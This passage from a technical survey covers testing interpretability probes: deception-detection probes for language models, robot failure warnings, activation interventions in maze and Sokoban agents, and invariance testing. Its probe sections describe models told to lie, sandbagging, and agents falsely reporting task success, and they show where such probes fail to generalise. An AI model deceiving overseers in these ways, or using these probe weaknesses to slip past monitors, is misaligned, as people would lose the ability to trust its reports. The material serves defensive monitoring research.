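The researchers added their changes one at a time. The score under the same persona prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when they read the activations at the marker that ends the reply instead of at the statement's last word. Putting the statements in chat format left it at 0.885. Neither change fixed the compliance test, where the score was still 0.105. Adding the forced wrong answers raised the compliance score to 1.000 and the persona score to about 0.975, even without the questions about chemical symbols.

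The perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, since the researchers built the training data to break those correlations. The persona score is better evidence because the questions and the style of answer are new. But truth and obedience conflict in the persona data, and the probe had already learned to handle that conflict from the forced answers, so the test was only partly unfamiliar.

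Under the same persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt did slightly better on Gemma 3, scoring 0.934. The new probe's weakest result was 0.693, for Gemma 3 playing a British wizard from the *Harry Potter* books.

A probe can pass tests for known confounders and still fail on other data. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 on the original persona data, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

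### Warning signs in a robot policy

OpenVLA is a policy with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looked for signs in the model's activations that the robot was about to fail. The robot attempted each of five simulated tasks 20 times per condition. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with a normal image, but in only 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

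A logistic probe was trained to identify the steps shortly before a failure, such as dropping an object or making no progress. On failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 using activations from layer 16. A comparison method that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, about chance.

The researchers then shifted the whole image, as if the camera had moved, and applied the same probe without retraining it. Its AUROC fell to 0.689. They also changed the colours, but no episode failed, so they could not score the probe. That is odd, since the robot had failed 43 of 100 episodes with normal colours.

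A score of 0.689 is evidence that the probe detects more than the black rectangle, but it might still be tracking poor image quality in general or how far the task has progressed. Progress is a plausible confounder because some of the recorded failures are episodes that ran out of time, so the steps before them always come late. A baseline that predicts failure from the step number alone would show how much of the 0.972 this could explain.

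A more basic problem is that the simulator loaded the same stored starting states, with the same random seed, for the runs that trained the probe and the runs that tested it. If the robot dropped a cup in one layout during a training run, the same layout could appear in a test run. The probe could then learn which moments precede failure in that layout without learning any general sign of failure. Splitting the data by episode does not prevent this if test episodes start from the same states as training episodes. The camera-shift test also reused these states, so even 0.689 may overstate how well the probe works in unfamiliar layouts.

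Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate these steps in retrospect. Their experiment has other weaknesses. They trained the probe to identify the last 20 steps before a failure but counted only the last 15 when testing it. They also examined only three of the model's 32 layers, and the AUROC was 0.801 at one of the other two they examined.

The probe was also impractical as an alarm, despite its high AUROC. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on episodes with normal images, and the probe gave 3.32 warnings per episode on those same episodes. Some warnings may have been justified, since the robot often fails even with normal images, but an operator could hardly stop the robot for every one. The rate on new episodes could differ.

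### Can more varied training data fix the problem?

Perhaps the probes fail because their training data are too narrow. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this idea on Gemma 3 models of four sizes. Kumar used system prompts to tell the models to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods, and trained the probes on the answers. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new answers of the same kind. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, about chance.

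When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.983. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it was 0.979. The increase from 0.485 to 0.983 overstates the benefit of the added styles because the second experiment also used a different layer of the larger model. At the new layer, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so adding them directly accounts for only 0.062 of the improvement. They may also have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose the new layer as part of the training with varied styles.

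The improved probe may still track the wrong feature. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. On the two model sizes where Kumar checked this, the original probes detected these examples just as reliably as actual lies, so they seem to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself, which could still be useful for a monitor. The original probes also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's separately measured beliefs.

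A probe can fail in a new setting even though the information it needs is present. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other forms of deception. It scored 0.874 when the model had to say whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 when it reported on such a trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a task. Probes trained on the new settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions in which those activations vary most.

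The researchers then used labelled examples from the new settings to find the components that transferred best, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play. With between 8 and 15 components, one score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 and the other from 0.606 to 0.832. Labels from the new setting may not be available in practice, so the researchers also had another language model judge which components looked general. Its choices raised the two scores to 0.881 and 0.662.

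The components with the most weight on role-play were mostly among the first 12, while those that transferred were scattered as far down as the 97th. This fits the account by Holstege and colleagues, in which a probe relies on whatever varies most.

### One probe for each kind of deception

A developer who knows which kind of deception matters could train a probe for that kind alone. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from a common method, which puts the same factual statement after an honest or a deceptive prompt and trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. They trained 2,000 variants on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts explained 2.5%.

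They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Across ten test datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797. But the researchers picked those probes using scores on the same data, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck.

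Two checks suggest that the advantage is not all luck. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The second check used data generated for each of the 16 types, so the probe that ought to match was known in advance. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Targeting therefore seems to help, but the probes are less specialised than their names suggest.

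In an example similar to the compliance test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and gave a truthful answer about known software problems. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies correctly classified it as honest. The standard probe may have responded to a conflict between the answer and the role.

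### A probe that transfers across prompts

The most encouraging transfer result comes from agents that use tools. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect final reports that falsely claim success, such as a summary of a file that the agent could not open. The probe combines activations from the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the reporting step itself. The dataset has 3,210 episodes from three models. Each task appears in three versions, with a prompt that urges the agent not to give up, a neutral prompt, or a prompt that asks for honesty about failures. The researchers kept all versions of a task together in either the training data or the test data.

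A probe trained without one type of prompt and tested on that type still had an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.93, almost the same as in the main experiment. The probe is therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of one prompt.

It could still be using a different shortcut. All 940 false reports came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, while 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful reports came from tasks that the agent could complete. The other 839 were honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. A detector that recognised only whether the task was impossible, and guessed among the impossible ones, would have an AUROC of

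1431/2270 + ½ × 839/2270 ≈ 0.82

The probe does better than this, so it must also distinguish false from honest reports on impossible tasks. But if it separated out the completed tasks perfectly, an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.83 on the impossible tasks, depending on the model, would be enough to match its overall score. This estimate assumes the test data have the same proportions as the whole dataset. Scoring the probe on the impossible tasks alone would show how well it distinguishes false reports from honest ones.

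The probe may be using the type of task. Removing the first-step activations lowered its AUROC on all three models, from 0.923 to 0.871 on one of them. The network computes those activations before the agent has done anything, so they can carry information about the task and the prompt but not about how the work went.

### Designing the data and the tests

These results support breaking the correlations in a probe's training data, then testing the probe on shifts it has not seen. In the maze, the researcher has to list and break the cheese's correlations with the corner, the mouse's position, the mouse's direction of travel and the time since the start. Starting the mouse at random squares would remove much of this correlation. If some combinations of these features are too rare to collect, the researcher can create them, as von Klinski and colleagues did with forced wrong answers.

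The second part guards against confounders that nobody listed. The test mazes should have new layouts and a different player controlling the mouse, and some should have unfamiliar colours or sizes. The researcher must not use these mazes for any decision about the probe, including the choice of layer and alarm threshold, because they would then no longer count as unseen. The researcher should also break down the results by suspected confounder as well as averaging them, because a probe that reads the mouse's position could have a high average score and still fail whenever the mouse is far from the cheese.

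## Testing whether the agent uses what a probe finds

Suppose a probe for the cheese's position passes every test described so far, including the tests for confounders. The mouse may still choose its moves without using that position. The image shows the cheese, and traces of it can survive to the middle of the network simply because no earlier layer discarded them. If W is the matrix of weights that the next layer applies to the activations h, a change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect on that layer, because

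W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

A probe has its own weights, so it can read the cheese's position from such differences even though the rest of the network cannot respond to them. Later layers might also use the position for something other than choosing moves, such as the critic's estimate of future reward.

An activation intervention tests whether the agent uses a feature that a probe has found. The researcher changes some activations during a run, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and checks whether the agent's actions change as expected from the feature's supposed role.

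### Removing the feature

The most direct intervention is to delete the feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from language models' representations and measured the change in the models' performance. The method applies only where an ordinary probe has already found the property, since otherwise there is nothing to delete.

In the maze, the researcher might start with a linear probe for whether the cheese is in the left or right half. The probe reads its answer along one direction in the activations, its weight vector w, which we can scale to length 1. Nullspace projection subtracts the part of the activations that lies along w:

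h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe now gives the same answer for every maze. A new probe can often find a fainter version of the feature along another direction, so the researcher trains one on the altered activations, subtracts its direction as well, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the combined effect of rounds 0 to n as multiplication by

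P = I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where I leaves the activations unchanged and Rᵢ picks out the part that round i removes.

If the mouse relied on this information, its choice between left and right at a junction should stop depending on the cheese. It should still turn corners without hitting walls. If it starts hitting them, it has lost more than information about the cheese.

That can easily happen, because the direction that carries one feature usually overlaps with others. Suppose a network has only two activations, h = (3, 1), and the probe direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·h is 2.6, and the projection changes h to (1.44, −1.08). If the first activation also encoded the distance to a wall, a later layer that relied on it now receives 1.44 instead of 3. The problem grows with each round of projection. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic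 Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, note that repeated nullspace projection makes random changes to the activations along with the intended one. They found two alternatives more targeted. Mean projection removes only the direction that joins the average activations of the two classes, and LEACE makes the smallest average change that prevents any linear probe from predicting the feature. Whichever method researchers choose, they should also test the agent with the same number of random directions removed instead. If that harms the agent as much, the original result isn't evidence that the agent uses the feature.

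It is also hard to interpret a result where removing the feature has no effect. The projection guarantees only that a linear probe fails, so the network could still be using a non-linear version of the feature or a second copy of it. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese if either of two groups of channels indicates where the cheese is. Deleting the feature from either group alone changes nothing, even though the mouse needs at least one of them. The problem is worse for agents with memory, because they can store the cheese's position at one step and retrieve it later.

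### Swapping and setting activations

A researcher can also change the feature's value instead of deleting it. In activation patching, also called resampling, the replacement comes from another run. The researcher runs the network on maze B, records the activations thought to carry the cheese's position, and copies them into a run on maze A. If the network uses those activations to locate the cheese, the mouse in maze A should act as though the cheese were where it is in maze B. When the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the swap serves as a control and should change nothing, however different the walls are.

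The researcher can also set the activations to a chosen value, or push them in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here v might be a probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, and α sets the strength. The prediction can be very specific, for example that the mouse will walk to one particular square, which random damage is unlikely to produce. But success shows only that the later layers can respond to v, not that they normally do. The function-vector experiments described earlier are a reason for caution, because steering sometimes worked where no probe could find the answer it produced.

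### The maze network's eleven cheese channels

Mini and colleagues made the early case for such experiments on agents. They first studied behaviour by running the network on 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the top-right block and the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some square, called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so cheese clearly affects where it goes, even though it often heads for the corner instead.

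Always predicting "reaches the cheese" is therefore right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time, which eliminates more than a third of the errors. Its three inputs were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Larger distances made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese.

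The last of the three, straight-line distance to the cheese, is surprising because walls block straight lines, so a mouse that wanted only to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence is thin. Dropping straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect was sometimes zero in networks trained with other cheese regions. They also conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, but a single rule that gives the cheese more weight when it is close would fit the same data.

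Next they inspected by eye, without training a probe, the 128 channels of the layer about halfway through the network. When they moved the cheese around, the high activations in 11 of the channels followed it.

To test whether the mouse uses these channels, they swapped in the channels' activations from other mazes and recorded the most probable action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is evidence that the cheese's position matters. The changes in the 11% may occur because the channels also carry other information, or because the swap itself does some damage. The 40% is hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese would change the mouse's first step. It would not always do so, since the new route may start in the same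 direction and the mouse may ignore the cheese.

A smaller experiment on 30 mazes added a control with 11 other channels chosen at random. It measured the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location in the other maze made almost no difference for the random channels. It did matter for the cheese-tracking channels, but more than two-thirds of the 1.26% appears even when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Mini and colleagues admit that this is weaker than their hypothesis predicted. Averaging over every square probably dilutes the effect, because most squares in a maze have only one sensible way to go.

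One experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5 at the point on channel 55's grid that corresponds to a chosen square. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner, but the edit raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance.

They measured this by taking the direct route to a square and computing the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit, of +1.0, in all 11 channels. The difference compounds over a route. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a single pause or wrong turn 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. (It may reach the square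 more often than that, after some hesitation.)

Placing real cheese on the square worked even better. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. This is plausible, because all the information that reaches the later layers must pass through this layer, and they left 117 of its channels unedited. If those channels also respond to cheese, they still indicate that there is none after an edit. But the edit may also have worked less well because a single spike is a poor substitute for the pattern of activations of various sizes that real cheese produces across a channel, even in the 11 channels that they did find.

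They also tried an edit that bears on what the channels are for. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect, though it should have strengthened the attraction if the vector controlled how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. These results suggest that the vector is more likely to represent the presence of cheese at a certain spot than a desire for cheese.

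### Plans in a Sokoban agent

A probe for what an agent will do later is more interesting than a probe for the cheese, since the image does not show the agent's future moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for information about future moves in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

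The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no separate model of the game to search with. It has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 activations for every square of the board, and it updates these memories three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
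- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The labels depend on what happens later in the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after it ended. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smaller probe uses only the 32 activations at the square, so it has 160 parameters for the five classes. The larger one uses a 3-by-3 patch around the square and has 1,440 parameters. Because most squares are labelled "never", the researchers used macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. The table gives the range of scores across the agent's three layers, where each score is the average of the paper's F1 figures for the individual classes.

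| Feature | Parameters | Probe on activations | Probe on the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 160 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 1,440 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 160 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 1,440 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The small probe does almost as well as the large one, so the network seems to store each prediction at the matching square of its memory. The raw board is an easier baseline to beat than the gap suggests, because a probe that receives only the contents of one square cannot work out a route. The gap shows that the agent has combined information from elsewhere on the board, but not that it did so by planning.

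Bush and colleagues applied the small probe to every square at once and drew its outputs as arrows. The arrows tended to join into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from one update to the next, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In levels where a short route would have blocked a corridor, it sometimes appeared first and a longer one then replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in some levels but not others.

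These are selected examples, but measurements point the same way. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those updates. They also looked at levels where an obvious first push would seal off a corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridors were shortest and three extra moves when they were longest. A search that works back from the far end of the corridor would also take longer in longer corridors.

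The agent might still have chosen its moves by some other process, with the arrows as a by-product. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the arrows. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. At each step, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" at the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the direction of the long route at its start, until the agent had set off along it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

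| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the agent's-path levels, the random vectors sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, about three times in ten, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can divert the agent. Their success rates varied widely between the five sets, with standard deviations as large as the averages. The comparison with random vectors weakens the evidence for box routes at layer 1, where the 56.2% success rate is only 25 percentage points higher than theirs. The other results are much stronger, especially for box routes at layer 3.

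Weak edits did little. Very strong edits also failed, which Bush and colleagues attribute to the activations being pushed outside their normal range. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong.

An edit that makes an agent take a worse route may merely have confused it. Bush and colleagues therefore built another 200 levels in which the agent always mistakenly sealed off a corridor with its first push. It solved none of them without extra time. Some edits to its plan, such as adding an arrow leading into the corridor, let it solve levels without extra time. Confusing an agent should rarely make it better at a puzzle, so this result is the strongest evidence that the agent acts on the arrows. However, at layer 2, an arrow for the box alone worked no better than a random vector.

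Finding an edit that works is harder than finding something to decode. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the question from the Sokoban study and the means to investigate it, but no access to the paper or the internet. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. They did better on the probing results than on the interventions or how plans form, and they did not discover that the agent searches from both ends. Chung worked on both papers and the experimental setup was the same, so this is only a partly independent replication.

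### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Every intervention creates activations that the network did not produce by itself, and these can trigger computations that never happen in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a risk even when the network itself produced each inserted value. If a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. Swapping 11 channels out of 128 between mazes can create unnatural combinations in the same way.

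Such a combination does no harm if later layers cannot respond to the difference. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which it does matter. The network has four inputs and answers "A" if any of its three hidden units is active. One of those units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is silent for every natural input. The researchers took a natural "B" input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now has the value 0.5 and the other two are off, so the network answers "A" by a route that no real "A" ever takes. Someone who saw only the answer would conclude that the added vector is how the network represents "A".

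One precaution is to check how far the edited activations are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for the language model Gemma 3. It compares a position in the text where edits changed the model's stated confidence with the next position. The edits moved the activations about equally far from normal at both positions but had very different effects. This is good evidence that general disruption did not cause the change in confidence, but it does not exclude a hidden route like the one in the small network, which might exist at only one of the positions.

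Distance is a poor guide to such pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. By repeating an intervention with the pathways switched off, the researchers could tell whether its success had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

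On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. These false successes therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

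They also found that searching for an edit makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through those pathways. This problem is less likely to affect the two agent studies, because the researchers found their channels and directions by reading the activations and did not train them to change behaviour, though Mini and colleagues did tune the strength of their edits for effect.

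Liu and Chen's own test records the range of each neuron downstream of the edit during natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the edited run with each of these neurons held within its range and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test identified the false successes with AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROCs on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

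In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions of any type failed the test. This is only partly reassuring, because the test detected no more than 2.6% of the false successes when the planted pathway kept each neuron in range, so the true rate of false successes could be higher. Also, when the researchers barred the search method from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement seemed to depend on neurons outside their natural range.

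Both tasks were choices between two words, so the results may not hold for a maze network with one activation forced to +5.5. A researcher could apply the same test to the maze network by placing real cheese on the target square in many mazes, recording the range of every later activation, and keeping those activations within their recorded ranges during the edited run. If the mouse still walked to the target, the edit would probably be working through activity that real cheese also produces.

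## How to test a policy's invariance under transformations of its input

Invariance tests compare how the agent behaves on related inputs, without examining its activations. Some changes to the input should not affect the agent's behaviour, while others, such as mirroring the maze, should change it predictably.

### When two situations call for matching actions

A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. It is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, put both ideas in one equation. If g transforms the inputs of a function f, and k transforms its outputs, then f is equivariant when

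f(g(x)) = k(f(x))

and invariance is the special case in which k changes nothing. A recoloured wall calls for invariance. A mirrored maze calls for equivariance, where k swaps left and right but leaves up, down and "stay put" alone. Their own example is CartPole, a standard control problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. A pole that falls to the right needs the mirror image of the pushes for one that falls to the left.

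We can expect matching actions only if the transformation preserves the problem's rewards and transitions:

r(g(s), k(a)) = r(s, a)

P(g(s′) | g(s), k(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and P gives the probability of each next state s′. Both g and k must be reversible. The matching action in the transformed state must earn the same reward and lead to the transformed version of the same next state. A mirrored maze meets these conditions, but a CoinRun level turned upside down does not, because gravity would still pull the agent downwards. In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state the conditions for worlds that resemble a game board, such as Sokoban, where the transformation must also preserve which squares connect to which.

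To see what follows from the conditions, let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b)

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions b. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution. Now define a second function, Q′(s, a) = Q(g(s), k(a)). Substituting the two conditions shows that Q′ satisfies the same equation, so it must be the same function:

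Q(g(s), k(a)) = Q(s, a)

An action is therefore among the best in s exactly when its counterpart is among the best in g(s). A policy that chooses with equal probability among the best actions is optimal, and it obeys

π(k(a) | g(s)) = π(a | s)

which is the relation that the test checks. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this proof. It shows that some optimal policy has the property, but other optimal policies may lack it. The paper also claims that a deterministic policy with the property always exists, but that proof assumes that mirroring preserves an ordering of the actions. Swapping left and right reverses their order, and the second maze below is a counterexample.

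(The term "policy invariance" also names a different result, about which changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged.)

Many real symmetries are only approximate, as when one of a robot's motors is slightly weaker than the other. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Lan, 2026) bounds the effect for systems that run in continuous time. If the transitions match exactly and the rewards differ by at most ε, the best achievable returns from s and g(s) differ by at most ε/β, where β is the discount rate. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.2. The bound does not cover actions, since a tiny asymmetry can decide which of two nearly equal actions is better.

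### A mirrored maze worked by hand

In a maze with two rows of three squares, the mouse is in the middle of the bottom row, the cheese is at the top right, and a wall blocks the way up from the mouse's square. Reaching the cheese earns 10, and γ is 0.9. Going right and then up takes two moves, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left first takes four moves, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Bumping into a wall or staying put first wastes one move, so the trip takes three, for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

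| First move | Return with cheese at top right | Return in the mirrored maze |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 7.29 | 9 |
| Right | 9 | 7.29 |
| Up, down or stay put | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Suppose a trained policy goes right with probability 0.90 in the first maze, goes left with probability 0.04, and takes each other action with probability 0.02. In the mirrored maze, it should go left with probability 0.90. If it instead goes left with probability 0.30 and right with probability 0.64, something besides the cheese is making it go right.

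To measure the discrepancy, swap left and right in the second set of probabilities and compare it with the first. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|0.90 − 0.30| + |0.04 − 0.64|) = 0.60

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. The Jensen–Shannon distance is a common alternative. If m is the average of the two distributions p and q, it is

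√(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)), where KL(p, m) = Σ p log₂(p/m)

It also runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.59 here. Total variation is easier to interpret, because it is the largest difference in the probability of any action or group of actions.

If the cheese is instead in the middle of the top row, the mouse can reach it in three moves by going around to the left or the right, so always going left is optimal. But this maze is its own mirror image, so the network receives the same picture twice and goes left both times, when the relation requires it to go right the second time. The total variation distance is 1, the worst possible score, even though the mouse made no mistake. Among optimal policies, only one that goes left and right equally often would pass.

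In *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) call states that mirroring leaves unchanged neutral, and show that perfect symmetry can be harmful in them. For example, when a two-legged robot stands with its feet together, a deterministic symmetric policy cannot raise only the left foot. Mirroring leaves the state unchanged, so the policy would have to raise the right foot too. The robot could jump with both legs, but it would land in another neutral state.

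Ties also occur in asymmetric mazes, for example in an open room where many routes are equally short. One remedy is to count a violation only when the policy prefers an action in the transformed maze whose counterpart was not among the best in the original maze. Another is to compare returns instead of actions.

Whether a switch between equally good actions counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the mouse reaches a junction where both turns are equally good, and it turns left when the walls are grey and right when they are blue. This is no evidence of poor performance, but it refutes the claim that wall colour has no influence on the mouse's behaviour.

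### Testing without knowing the right answer

A short program can find the best moves in a maze, but nobody has such a program for driving a car through traffic, so a tester has no correct answers to compare a driving policy's outputs with. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing gets around it by checking whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as they should be. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a).

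A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a requirement that if two inputs are related in one specified way, the program's outputs must be related in another. The equation for π above is one example, but a relation can also be looser. For example, a policy that lands a spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity increases, even if nobody knows exactly how much more. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes another idea, proposed by Eniser and colleagues in 2022, that a policy has a bug if it solves a problem but fails an easier version of it.

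These relations depend on assumptions about the task. DeepRoad, one of the systems in the 2023 review, turned road images into rainy or snowy versions and looked for changes in a driving network's output. Expecting the output to stay the same is reasonable for steering round a bend, but a good driver would slow down in snow, so the same relation would be wrong for speed.

### Running the test

The researcher should write down the relation before seeing any results, including when it applies and how large a difference counts as a violation. The transformation also needs care, because leaving out part of it may create a state that could never occur, and the policy's reaction to that state would be hard to interpret. Zhen and colleagues explain that mirroring CartPole requires reversing the signs of the pole's angle, its rate of turning, the cart's velocity and the push. Mirroring a two-legged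 robot also requires exchanging the readings from the left and right legs.

Next, the researcher generates pairs of inputs and checks that each pair meets the conditions. In the maze, the researcher could run a shortest-path program on both versions. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) uses a similar check when testing neural networks that approximate the solutions of optimisation problems. It solves both versions of each problem with a conventional program before evaluating the network, and allows for problems with more than one best solution.

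If a symmetry holds in some states and breaks in others, the tester has to find out where it breaks. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) trains two models to predict what happens next, only one of which must respect the symmetry. Their predictions tend to diverge in states where the symmetry breaks. The method was designed for training, but a tester could use it to exclude those states from an invariance test.

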